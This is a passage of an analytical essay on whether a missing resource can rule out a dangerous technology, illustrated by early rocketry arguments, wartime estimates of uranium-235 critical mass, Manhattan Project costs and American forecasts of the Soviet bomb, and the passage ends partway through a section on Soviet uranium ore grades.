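# Can a Missing Resource Rule Out a Dangerous Technology? Physical-Feasibility Arguments and How to Judge Them

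## What a missing-prerequisite argument claims

A missing-prerequisite argument is the claim that a dangerous capability will not arise because something it requires is unavailable. The missing thing may be a material, machine, skill, energy supply or piece of knowledge. Physicists made such arguments about the atomic bomb in 1939, and analysts now make them about biological weapons and artificial intelligence. For artificial intelligence, the scarce item is usually computing power or electricity. Some of these arguments are correct; for example, a state with no uranium and no way to get any will not build a uranium bomb.

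Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Capability C requires at least an amount q of resource R.
2. The actor has less than q.
3. The actor cannot get enough R, or a substitute for it, within time T.
4. Therefore C will not arise within T.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. People tend to state only that the actor lacks R and leave the other premises unstated. But any one of the premises can be false while the others are true, and the early history of flight and rocketry has an example of each case.

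The required amount, q, depends on the route, meaning the sequence of steps from what the actor has now to the capability. An impossibly large figure for one route therefore doesn't show that the others are infeasible. In *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*, the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard (1919) calculated the launch mass needed to lift one pound to a height of 232 miles. The answer was more than six times the mass of the Earth with bundles of the ship rockets of his day, but between 10 and 90 pounds with rockets that expelled their gas at 3,500 to 7,000 feet per second.

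The claim that the actor lacks R can come from ignorance of what the actor has. Spufford's *Operation Backfire* describes a meeting of British space enthusiasts in a London pub in November 1944. One of them, Valentine Cleaver, had just been told in America that nobody could build a large rocket with current technology and that the German ones were propaganda. During the meeting, a German V-2, a 12-tonne missile with a one-tonne warhead, landed close enough to shake the building.

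The claim that the actor cannot get R or a substitute is usually the hardest to establish, because it covers everything the actor might try, including older and cruder processes that experts no longer think about. The astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote at the start of the twentieth century that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could make a practical flying machine. To know that, he would have had to survey the combinations. At about that time, the Wright brothers were building an aeroplane with a petrol engine. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected this claim and others like it in his book *Profiles of the Future* (1962). Arsov (2025) reproduces long extracts from the book in *Quotes*.

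### Four kinds of limit

How long a shortage lasts depends on its cause. The laws of nature set physical limits, which is why a cup of coffee will not reheat itself in a cold room. A stock limit comes from the total amount of a resource that anyone can obtain, as when a car has one tank of petrol and no filling station ahead. A rate limit comes from the speed of production or delivery. For example, a garden tap may take an hour to fill a paddling pool, however full the reservoir is. A shortage can also come from lack of skill, as when a beginner buys a violin in the morning and cannot play it that evening.

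Only a physical limit supports the word "never". An actor can get around a stock limit by finding more of the resource or needing less of it. But a stock limit does come close to "never" when physics sets a minimum for the amount required and the whole obtainable supply is below that minimum. Anyone arguing this has to show both the minimum and the shortfall. Under a rate limit, if supply arrives at r units a year, the actor has the required amount, q, after q/r years, or sooner if someone adds another source. People can learn missing skills or hire those who have them, although tacit knowledge (skill that comes from practice and is hard to convey in writing) can make this slow.

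Most capabilities have several prerequisites, so showing that one is scarce does not show that it limits the capability. A baker with flour for ten cakes and eggs for two can make only two cakes. Eggs are the binding constraint, the prerequisite whose shortage sets the pace or size of the result, so that relaxing any other has no effect. If the baker gets enough eggs, flour or the oven becomes the binding constraint instead. In general, if each unit of output needs q₁ of one resource, q₂ of another and so on, and the actor holds S₁, S₂ and so on, then output is the smallest of the ratios S₁/q₁, S₂/q₂ and so on. A missing-prerequisite argument is in effect a bet that a particular ratio is the smallest and will stay too small until T.

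### Existence proofs

An existence proof can quickly and decisively refute a claimed physical limit. It is a working example, often from nature, which shows that something is physically possible. Birds were an existence proof for heavier-than-air flight. More recently, the chemist Richard Smalley objected to molecular manufacturing, the idea of machines that build objects molecule by molecule. He argued that atoms would stick to the "fingers" of any such machine, and called the problem fundamental. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* offers the ribosome, the structure in living cells that assembles proteins, as an existence proof, since ribosomes could not work if the sticking problem were fundamental.

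An existence proof rules out the claim that physics forbids a technology, but very little else. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, an essay on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones grants that cell biology shows advanced nanotechnology to be possible in principle, and adds that the open question is how to do it in practice. Every ribosome comes from a cell that already had ribosomes, but an engineer who wants to build a different sort of molecular assembler has no such cell to start from. A capability is reachable only if there is a route on which the actor can take each step with what the earlier steps have supplied. An existence proof shows where such a route might end, but not that one exists from the actor's starting point.

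Optimists about technology often leave out when something will become possible. In Edge's *Drexler's Law*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed as a law that physical technology evolves toward the limits set by physical law. That may be true, but the law includes no dates. Clarke was open about the same omission, saying he was concerned with what people could eventually do and did not mind whether it took ten years or ten thousand. But timing is most of what matters to anyone preparing against a danger.

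### Bickerton and the Moon rocket

Alexander William Bickerton was the first professor of chemistry at Canterbury College in New Zealand, and Christchurch City Libraries' *Professor A W Bickerton* names Ernest Rutherford as his most famous pupil. In 1926 he dismissed sending a projectile to the Moon as "basically impossible" and gave figures to support this. Clarke quotes the figures, and Darling gives the same ones in *Bickerton, Alexander William (1842–1929)*.

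Bickerton wrote that a projectile needs a speed of 7 miles a second to escape the Earth's gravity. One gram moving at that speed has 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew of, holds less than 1,500 calories per gram. So the explosive has only about a tenth of the energy it would need to escape, even if it carried nothing else.

His arithmetic is correct. Seven miles a second is 11,265 metres a second, slightly above the modern escape speed of about 11,200. At that speed, one gram has a kinetic energy (half the mass times the square of the speed) of about 63,450 joules. At 4.18 joules to the calorie, that is 15,180 calories, exactly his number. His value for nitroglycerine is also about right.

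Clarke's first complaint was that Bickerton had picked the wrong substance, since kerosene burning in liquid oxygen releases more energy for its weight than nitroglycerine does. This is true, but a better fuel would also have failed Bickerton's test. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovskiy (1903), in *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines*, had looked for the most energetic usable mixture and settled on hydrogen and oxygen, at 3,825 calories per gram, a quarter of what Bickerton demanded. Spacecraft leave the Earth on chemical fuel even though no chemical fuel in use today passes his test.

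Clarke's second complaint is more fundamental. Bickerton compared the energy in a gram of explosive with the energy that gram would need to escape the Earth, but the explosive doesn't have to leave. A rocket can burn its fuel close to the ground and give a good part of the energy to a small payload. When the Soviet probe Luna 2 hit the Moon in 1959, most of its several hundred tons of propellant had never risen more than a few miles above Russia. Bickerton was right that no explosive held 15,180 calories per gram and that chemists would not find a practical one that did. But this proved only that a lump of explosive cannot lift all of itself out of the Earth's gravity, which reaching the Moon does not require.

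How much fuel the job does require follows from the rocket equation, which Tsiolkovskiy derived and Shortt (2017), in *Learn the rocket equation, part 1*, explains in plain terms. Suppose a rocket of mass m throws a little gas backwards at exhaust speed u. Momentum balances, so the rocket's gain in speed, dv, satisfies m dv = −u dm, where dm is the (negative) change in the rocket's mass. Each gain in speed therefore costs a fixed fraction of whatever mass remains, and adding up the small steps gives

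m₀/m₁ = exp(Δv/u)

where m₀ is the mass at launch, m₁ the mass when the fuel has run out, and Δv the total gain in speed. The left-hand side is the mass ratio. For a gain of 11.2 kilometres a second the equation gives these results:

| Exhaust speed | What would give it | Launch mass per kg that escapes | Propellant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 km/s | Hydrogen and oxygen, as Tsiolkovskiy estimated | 7 kg | 86% |
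| 4.5 km/s | Hydrogen and oxygen, roughly as in a good engine | 12 kg | 92% |
| 3.5 km/s | Nitroglycerine, if all its energy became motion | 24 kg | 96% |
| 3.0 km/s | Kerosene and oxygen, roughly | 42 kg | 98% |
| 2.1 km/s | Smokeless powder, as in Goddard's calculations | 190 kg | 99.5% |
| 0.3 km/s | An ordinary powder rocket of 1919 | 9 million billion kg | nearly all |

Even Bickerton's own explosive, nitroglycerine, gives a mass ratio of 24 to 1. Clarke had said that each pound of payload would need at least ten pounds of nitroglycerine, which is the minimum based on energy alone. The true figure is higher because the exhaust gases carry off more than half of the energy.

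These numbers leave out the speed a real rocket loses to gravity and air resistance on the way up. Goddard allowed for both in 1919, seven years before Bickerton wrote, and calculated that a rocket with an exhaust speed of 7,000 feet (2.1 kilometres) per second would need to weigh 602 pounds at launch for each pound that escapes. At half that exhaust speed, the figure rises to 351,000 pounds, even for a launch from 15,000 feet up.

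The structure also has to be light. A typical single-stage rocket is about 90 per cent propellant, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Rocket propellant*, which gives a mass ratio of 10. A ratio of 12 is a little higher than that, but a ratio of 42 is unrealistic because it leaves under 3 per cent of the launch mass for the tanks, engines and payload together. Goddard proposed stacking one rocket on another and dropping the first when it is empty. The ratios of the stages multiply, so two stages with ratios of about 6.5 each give a combined ratio of about 42, though the rocket is heavier at launch.

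Tsiolkovskiy also made a mistake. He assumed that hydrogen and oxygen would give an exhaust speed of 5.7 kilometres a second, but Shortt puts the theoretical speed at 5.2 and the speed in real engines at 4.4. Using 4.4 raises the mass ratio from 7 to about 13, which makes the rocket harder to build, but his conclusion still holds. Better data would not have fixed Bickerton's argument, because his error was in what he chose to compare.

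A bench test disproved a second supposed physical limit, that a rocket could not work in a vacuum because it would have nothing to push against. Goddard had already fired his steel chambers in a vacuum and measured nearly the same exhaust speed as in air when the *New York Times* declared in 1920 that such a rocket was impossible. Wooster Physicists' *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* recounts that the newspaper printed its correction the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon in 1969.

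In 1926, rocket builders lacked engineering skill and money. Goddard (1921), in *That Moon Rocket Proposition*, blamed his slow progress on inadequate support. In March 1926 he flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which weighed 10 pounds and rose 41 feet. A sceptic who said that year that a moon rocket was decades away would have been right.

### What a wrong answer costs

Declaring a danger impossible removes the reason for every precaution against it, even a cheap one, while calling it unlikely can leave some precautions worth paying for. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people and some precaution would halve the toll. If the catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the precaution saves 5,000 lives on average, and a government might well pay for it. The same precaution saves nobody if the chance is zero, so it isn't worth any money.

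In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run the American wartime research effort, told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket able to deliver an atomic bomb to a chosen city was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union flew its first intercontinental missile in August 1957. Twelve years may count as many, so the forecast is hard to call false. But Bush also wished the American public would leave such rockets out of their thinking. That advice was worse than the forecast, because if a defence takes ten years to build, a country that expects the weapon in twelve must start within two.

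Clarke's collection of such verdicts shows that experts sometimes wrongly call things impossible, but it doesn't show how often. Clarke looked for failures, and nobody compiles the correct verdicts, such as patent examiners' rejections of perpetual-motion machines. His examples can therefore make readers too quick to dismiss claims of impossibility, and they are not enough to support his law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong.

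Wrongly concluding that a dangerous technology can be built also does harm. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) warned that self-replicating machines might run out of control, a danger that became known as grey goo. By 2004 Drexler was writing that nobody could build such machines with the tools then available, and that molecular manufacturing did not need them. In the meantime, the fear had taken up much of the public argument about nanotechnology. Money, expert time and public patience are limited, so using them on a danger that nobody can yet produce leaves less for dangers that people can already produce.

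## The atomic bomb, 1939–1945: how much uranium was needed

In 1939 the missing prerequisite for an atomic bomb was a rare form of uranium, uranium-235. Atoms of the same element can differ in weight, and the different versions are called isotopes. About 99.3 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-238, and most of the rest is the slightly lighter uranium-235. When a neutron (one of the particles that make up atomic nuclei) hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split in two. This process, called fission, releases a lot of energy and two or three more neutrons. If, on average, more than one of these splits another nucleus, the reaction grows. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface. The smallest amount of material that can sustain the reaction is called the critical mass. Raising the share of uranium-235, called enrichment, is difficult because the two isotopes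 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to sort them by a weight difference of little more than 1 per cent.

### Bohr's objection

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought the news of fission to the United States in January 1939. Within weeks he had worked out that the fission seen with slow neutrons came from the rare isotope uranium-235. On 16 April he and several colleagues at Princeton discussed whether anyone could make a bomb from it. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) reports that Bohr thought nobody could expect to separate enough uranium-235, and that he said, "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb."

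At a meeting in Washington at the end of April, Bohr insisted that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. His objection was about supply, which was reasonable because no plant anywhere could separate uranium isotopes in bulk. But the objection also depended on how much uranium-235 a bomb required, which nobody had calculated.

Physicists guessed that a bomb would need a large amount of uranium. In March 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wrote that a bomb would very likely be too heavy for an aeroplane, though a boat could carry it. Wendell Furry of Harvard spoke of a mass of uranium-235 a yard in diameter, which as a solid ball would weigh more than seven tonnes. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) quotes the British physicist Charles Frank, who recalled that when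 war broke out many scientists would have guessed a critical mass in tons.

Most of the early work concerned ordinary uranium, often mixed with water or a similar material to slow the neutrons. Calculations for ordinary uranium show that a chain reaction needs a huge quantity or is impossible, because uranium-238 absorbs so many of the neutrons. Physicists seem to have carried these large estimates over to pure uranium-235, which contains no uranium-238.

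### The 600-gram estimate

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were refugee physicists working in Birmingham. Peierls had published a formula for critical mass in 1939 but had not worked out a figure for uranium-235. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age*, a 2020 history, describes how Frisch came to Peierls's office in February 1940 and asked what would happen if they considered only this lighter isotope. By March they had written the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) for the British government. It began by granting that "arguments have been brought forward which seemed to exclude this possibility".

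Frisch and Peierls accepted those arguments for the cases other physicists had considered. In a block of ordinary uranium, collisions slow the neutrons to speeds at which uranium-238 readily absorbs them, and the reaction dies out. Slowing the neutrons further with water makes them better at splitting uranium-235, but they doubted that this would be enough. Even if it were, it would make a poor bomb. Each step of the reaction would take about a ten-thousandth of a second, so the uranium would heat up, expand and stop reacting after releasing only about as much energy as an ordinary explosive.

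Pure uranium-235 avoids both problems. It contains no uranium-238 to absorb the neutrons, and fast neutrons can split its nuclei, so nothing has to slow them down. Frisch and Peierls estimated that the reaction would grow some 25,000 times faster than one with slow neutrons, fast enough to release much of its energy before the material flew apart. They put the critical mass at about 600 grams, a metal sphere the size of a golf ball.

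The modern value is about 46 kilograms, roughly 77 times as much. Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, traces the error to their figure for how readily a fast neutron splits uranium-235, which was about eight times too high. They seem to have taken it from a Paris experiment that measured every kind of collision in natural uranium, not only fissions. This made the radius of their ball about a quarter of the true one. Mass grows with the cube of the radius, so a fourfold error in radius becomes a 64-fold error in mass. They also assumed too low a density for the metal, which accounts for the rest of the difference.

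Other physicists soon suspected that 600 grams was too low. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, noticed that it clashed with an American measurement and set up experiments in Liverpool to find out. The estimates then moved as follows:

| Date | Source of the estimate | Critical mass of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD Committee, Britain | 9 kg likely, 43 kg at worst |
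| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences, United States | 2–100 kg |
| Early 1942 | Anonymous report to the German army | 10–100 kg |
| March 1943 | Los Alamos laboratory, United States | about 60 kg |
| Today | Computer simulation | 46 kg |

The German figure may cover plutonium, another bomb material, as well as uranium.

All of these estimates are in kilograms, and that was enough to settle whether a bomb was worth pursuing. Frisch and Peierls had sketched a separation plant that would make 100 grams of enriched uranium a day. At that rate, 600 grams would take six days, 46 kilograms about 15 months, and Furry's seven-tonne ball about 200 years. A government at war could plan around a 15-month delay or build a bigger plant, but cutting 200 years to two would take a plant a hundred times larger, which would be much harder to build. Larger amounts would also require more ore. Even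 with perfect separation, 46 kilograms of uranium-235 requires about 6.6 tonnes of natural uranium, while seven tonnes requires 1,000 tonnes.

Later events suggest that the error was not what made the case persuasive, and that a government told "46 kilograms" in 1940 would still have been interested. *The atomic bomb* (2026) recounts that the memorandum led Britain to set up the MAUD Committee to examine the physics and enrichment methods. In 1941 the committee reported that a uranium bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war, with 43 kilograms as its pessimistic figure. The American academy also backed the bomb, although its range went up to 100 kilograms.

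Frisch and Peierls had also named the critical size as the only uncertainty. They warned that a larger value would make the bomb harder to build, and proposed separating a small sample of uranium-235 to settle the question.

The uncertainty did cause trouble once engineers had to build something. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, asked scientists in Chicago how accurate their figure was for the material needed in each bomb. He expected to hear 25 or 50 per cent, but they told him it was right to within a factor of ten. In *Groves on Making the Bomb*, he compares himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. The estimate was good enough for deciding to start the project, but it was nearly useless for deciding how large to make the factories.

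### Heisenberg and the tons

Germany also had a uranium project, and Werner Heisenberg was its best-known physicist. According to a popular story, he miscalculated the critical mass, got a figure in tons, and so discouraged Germany from pursuing the bomb.

The story rests mainly on what Heisenberg said at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge where the British held ten German scientists after the war in Europe and secretly recorded them. When news of Hiroshima arrived on 6 August 1945, he refused at first to believe that the bomb was atomic. He could not imagine that the Americans had tons of pure uranium-235. When the chemist Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, asked why Heisenberg used to tell him that 50 kilograms would be enough, Heisenberg avoided the question.

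Later that evening Heisenberg gave Hahn a calculation. If each fission releases two neutrons, 80 doublings produce about 10²⁴ neutrons, enough for a great explosion. A neutron travels about 6 centimetres between collisions. After 80 steps in random directions, it is typically about 54 centimetres from where it started (6 times the square root of 80), so Heisenberg took 54 centimetres as the radius of the bomb. He said this would weigh about a ton, but a uranium ball of that size would weigh about 13 tons.

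Like Bickerton with the Moon rocket, Heisenberg mistakenly set a condition that a bomb does not have to meet. His ball is large enough for a line of neutrons to go through all 80 steps without leaving it, but a chain reaction can lose many of its neutrons as long as those that remain cause more than one new fission for each old one. On 14 August, eight days after Hiroshima, Heisenberg gave his fellow prisoners a lecture with an essentially correct theory and a radius of 6.2 centimetres.

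In a 1998 book, the historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued that Heisenberg had made the 54-centimetre mistake early in the war and kept to it until Hiroshima. Rose's evidence was a ratio in Heisenberg's 1939 and 1940 reports to the German army. Meyer and Schwarz reread the reports and concluded that Rose had misunderstood the ratio. It compares the neutrons escaping from a ball of uranium with those supplied by a separate neutron source, and it correctly becomes infinite at the critical size. Rose had mistaken the source's neutrons for neutrons produced inside the uranium. Heisenberg also wrote in the reports that an explosion needs almost pure uranium-235. But the reports deal with reactors, which release fission energy slowly, and he never went on to calculate a critical mass for a bomb.

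There is also evidence that Heisenberg thought during the war that a bomb would need kilograms of material. Hahn remembered the figure of 50 kilograms, and the anonymous army report of 1942 gave 10 to 100. Some historians credit Heisenberg with the report's estimate, although nobody has shown that he wrote it. Field Marshal Erhard Milch later recalled asking him in June 1942 how big a bomb would have to be to destroy a city like London, and being told about the size of a pineapple.

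Accounts differ on why Heisenberg spoke of tons in 1945. Meyer and Schwarz suggest that he was hiding what he knew, in case the British were listening, so that he could bargain with it later. They think he simplified the calculation he gave Hahn because Hahn was a chemist. But the idea that he was guarding against eavesdroppers is hard to reconcile with the recordings, in which he laughs at the suggestion of hidden microphones. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, prefers a simpler explanation: Heisenberg had only ever made a rough estimate, had spent three years on other work, and no longer remembered the number. Gottstein worked under Heisenberg after the war and writes in his defence, but others with less reason to be generous have reached a similar view. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* reports that Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los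 Alamos, concluded from the recordings that Heisenberg had not worked on a bomb. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025), which compares wartime calculations, also finds that he apparently made no bomb calculation before the Farm Hall lecture.

Heisenberg most likely never calculated during the war how much uranium a bomb needed, rather than getting the calculation wrong. A mistake of his would not explain Germany's decision anyway, because by 1942 the army had an estimate of the right order of magnitude. The government still gave up on a bomb because it expected the work to take too many years and too much industry. According to Gottstein, Heisenberg had concluded by 1941 that Germany could not build a bomb during the war, and that its enemies probably couldn't either. He may well have been right about Germany, which was short of nearly everything by the end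 of the war, but he was wrong about the United States, which started with far more industry to spare.

### What the bomb cost

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through 1945 at $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time, including $1.19 billion for the enrichment complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculates that about 80 per cent of the money went on plants to make the nuclear material, and only 4 per cent on Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), he argues that the bomb was more a feat of industrial production than of science.

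Frisch and Peierls had not foreseen this. They admitted that they knew too little about large chemical plants to estimate the cost, but called it "certainly not prohibitive", and they thought that a separation plant could be small enough not to attract attention. Bohr's instinct about the size of the industrial task was much better than theirs.

The workforce peaked at 125,310 people in mid-1944, less than two years after the project had existed mostly on paper. Many workers stayed only briefly, so the total number who took part was much larger. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or one in every 250 Americans.

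Oak Ridge also used a great deal of electricity, though less than many accounts claim. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, found from the records that the site used about 200 million kilowatt-hours in August 1945, its peak month, or 0.9 per cent of national generation. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, one of the project's senior officers, wrote that it took one-seventh of all the power generated in the country, and a government history repeated the figure. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the site's share of the regional supplier's capacity, which was about one-eighth.

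When Bohr later saw Los Alamos and heard about the whole project, he reportedly told the physicist Edward Teller that the Americans had turned the country into a factory, just as he had said they would have to. This was a fair claim, since in 1939 he had identified isotope separation as the main obstacle, which is where most of the money went, and had seen that only a state could pay for it. But his estimate of "the entire efforts of a country" was too high for the United States, which spent less than 1 per cent of its war budget on the bomb and more than three times as much on tanks.

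A very expensive weapon is still feasible if a government is willing to pay for it. Inference's *A Letter* describes Bohr's relief in 1939 at concluding that nobody could produce a bomb. His conclusion assumed that no government would pay for one, but by the end of 1942 the United States was funding several methods of enrichment at once, without knowing which would work.

The United States was also paying for a route to the bomb that Bohr's argument did not cover. In December 1940 chemists and physicists at Berkeley discovered plutonium, an element that a reactor can make from the common uranium-238. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, a chemical plant can separate them without sorting isotopes. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima used uranium-235, but the one tested in New Mexico three weeks earlier and the one dropped on Nagasaki both used plutonium. Even if Bohr had been right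 that nobody could separate enough uranium-235, the United States could still have built an atomic bomb from plutonium.

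## The Soviet bomb, 1945–1949: who had the ore

After Hiroshima nobody could argue that an atomic bomb was impossible, and American officials began to ask how soon the Soviet Union would have one. General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in November 1945 that it would probably take 20 years, but it took less than four. Groves knew more than almost anyone else about uranium ore and precision industry, and he thought the Soviet Union lacked both prerequisites.

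### Groves's case

In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up the world's uranium and thorium, another metal that reactors can turn into bomb material. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes how Groves's staff first located the ore by reading tens of thousands of documents and gathering information on more than fifty countries. The Trust then secured exclusive rights to the richest known source, the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo.

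In a letter to the Secretary of War on 3 December, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97 per cent of output from the countries then producing uranium. South Africa, then in the British Empire, had 60 per cent of the large lower-grade deposits that companies could soon develop commercially, and Sweden had 40 per cent. Groves listed Russian deposits only in the poorest group, which a country might develop in ten years or more if it ignored the cost. Russia and Argentina together had 65 per cent of that group. Groves assumed that an atomic project needed at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. He thought that Russian ore would probably remain unavailable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

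His evidence on industry came from the companies that had built the American plants. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, recounts what they told him. An official of the chemical company DuPont, which had built an ammonia plant in Moscow, said that Soviet mechanics there "allowed machinery to pound itself to death". On 1 June 1945 four senior executives gave their views to the committee that was advising on the bomb:

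- Walter Carpenter of DuPont, which had built the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, thought a similar plant would take the Soviets at least four or five years, even with the basic plans. DuPont had relied on 10,000 to 15,000 other companies.
- George Bucher of Westinghouse allowed at least three years for a plant that enriched uranium with magnets, if captured German experts helped.
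- James White of Tennessee Eastman, which ran such a plant, doubted that the Soviets could make equipment precise enough for one.
- James Rafferty of Union Carbide allowed at least ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by passing it as a gas through very fine barriers. The barriers alone would take five.

Groves argued in a magazine in June 1948 that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb in under ten years, even if the Americans had sent it complete blueprints in August 1945. The diffusion plant had needed 12,000 construction drawings, and the plans for the whole Oak Ridge site would weigh more than 230 tons.

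### The forecasts

*How Long Until Armageddon?* (Gordin) collects many of the forecasts Americans made in these years. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces intelligence analysts' forecasts, and *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) adds several by scientists.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Franck Report, by Manhattan Project scientists | 3–4 years | 1948–1949 |
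| September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | about 10 years | 1955 |
| October 1945 | Groves, to the House of Representatives | 5–20 years | 1950–1965 |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 15–20 years, more likely 20 | 1960–1965 |
| November 1945 | Irving Langmuir, chemist | 3 years | 1948 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years | 1951 |
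| October 1946 | US intelligence | – | 1950–1953 |
| December 1947 | US intelligence | – | after 1950, and probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | US intelligence | – | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| | *First Soviet test* | | *29 August 1949* |

Groves assumed in his longest forecast that the Soviets would work in complete secrecy, and in his shortest that they would make an all-out effort and care little about security.

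Gordin argues that even the better forecasts overestimated the time the Soviets would need. Most did, but the Franck Report's upper figure was right and Langmuir's forecast was a year too early. Gordin also finds that people with more secret information tended to give longer forecasts. Groves, unlike most of the physicists, knew about the Trust's secret near-monopoly. But many of the physicists had worked with Soviet colleagues before the war and thought highly of them.

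Bethe and Seitz set out their reasoning most fully, in the essay "How Close Is the Danger?". They assessed Russia, France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland on their incentives, scientific talent, technical ability, starting point and access to uranium. Time's 1946 report *Science* summarises their conclusion that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years without stealing any secrets. Their estimate was about two years too long for the Soviet Union. France first tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, while Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland never did. But Bethe and Seitz were estimating how long a determined country would need, so countries that started late or never tried don't show that they were wrong.

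The intelligence forecasts became less accurate over time. In October 1946 the analysts predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and over the next two years they moved towards the later end of that range. In 1948 their most probable date was still five years away.

### The uranium in Germany

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, started with few staff and little uranium. His laboratory had a staff of 100 in 1944, including support workers, according to Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025) in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*. Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, reports that Kurchatov asked for 200 tonnes of pure uranium metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for a larger one that would make plutonium. In May 1945 he had seven tonnes of uranium oxide.

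That month Soviet search teams went to Germany. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) describes how two physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, learned from a paint factory's records that a company had shipped several hundred tons of uranium. The Soviet army's counterintelligence service arrested one of the company's managers, who said under interrogation that the uranium was in a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns of that name, and Khariton and Kikoin found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in a leather tannery in the tenth. Another team found nearly 100 tonnes at a factory north of Berlin. Kurchatov later put the total at 300 tonnes of uranium oxide and other compounds.

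So the Soviet Union had more than Groves's minimum of 100 tons several months before he wrote his letter. His percentages covered mines and deposits, but this uranium had already been mined. Some of it had come from the Belgian Congo before the Trust gained control of the ore there. The first Soviet reactor started in December 1946 with 46 tonnes, and the plutonium reactor started in 1948 with 150 tonnes. Oleynikov concludes that the German uranium was enough to run both at first, although Medvedev says that part of the second load came from new mines in Czechoslovakia and Germany.

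Groves was still right that uranium was a bottleneck. Ichikawa (2021), in *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days*, found that by the end of 1946 Soviet mines had produced less than half of what even the small first reactor needed. According to Khariton, Kurchatov believed the German uranium saved a year. If Kurchatov was right, the Soviet Union would have tested its bomb in about 1950 without that uranium, at least ten years earlier than Groves told the Senate to expect.

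### Ore that nobody had looked for

Before the war uranium was used mainly as a yellow pigment, so few people had searched for it, and most experts thought it was rare. The best-known European source was Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, which had supplied the ore for Marie and Pierre Curie's experiments. The Red Army occupied the mines in August 1945, according to Zeman's *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*. On 23 November, ten days before Groves's letter, a secret treaty made the Soviet Union the only buyer of Czechoslovak uranium.

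The richest deposits in Europe were across the border in Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany. Zeman notes that nobody knew this in August 1945. Groves did allow for undiscovered ore, but his examples were China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa. He did not mention Germany or Czechoslovakia. In 1946 the Soviet Union obtained about 101 tonnes of uranium, 62 of them from abroad.

The Soviet government also searched its own territory, sending out 90 prospecting parties in 1945 and many more over the next two years. By January 1947 they had found an estimated 1,400 tonnes. In the 1950s geologists began using trains and aircraft to survey for radiation, and discovered much larger deposits in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. By the mid-1960s the estimate had risen to 265,000 tonnes. The later finds played no part in the first bomb, but they show that an early count of known deposits is a poor guide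 to how much ore a country has.

### Poor ore and forced labour

American analysts called ore high-grade if it was at least 50 per cent uranium. Steury says Soviet ore was often as poor as 1 or 2 per cent, but the figures in the Russian documents Ichikawa used are far lower. In 1946 the average was 0.07 per cent in Central Asia, 0.05 per cent in Ukraine and 0.14 per cent at Jáchymov. East German ore averaged 0.15 per cent in 1948.

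These grades made uranium expensive, but not unobtainable. In 1946 Combine No. 6, the main mining enterprise in Central Asia, dug 18,000 tonnes of ore. At 0.07 per cent, this contained 12.6 tonnes of uranium, of which the processing plants recovered about 56 per cent, or 7 tonnes. At that rate, Kurchatov's 200 tonnes would take about 510,000 tonnes of ore. Medvedev's figures for 1947 show a much lower yield, which would raise this to 1.4 million tonnes. Even that is about what seven average British coal mines produced in a year at the time, at about 200,000 tonnes each. Commercial mines later worked ore that was not much richer, with a world average of 0.1 per cent in 1974.

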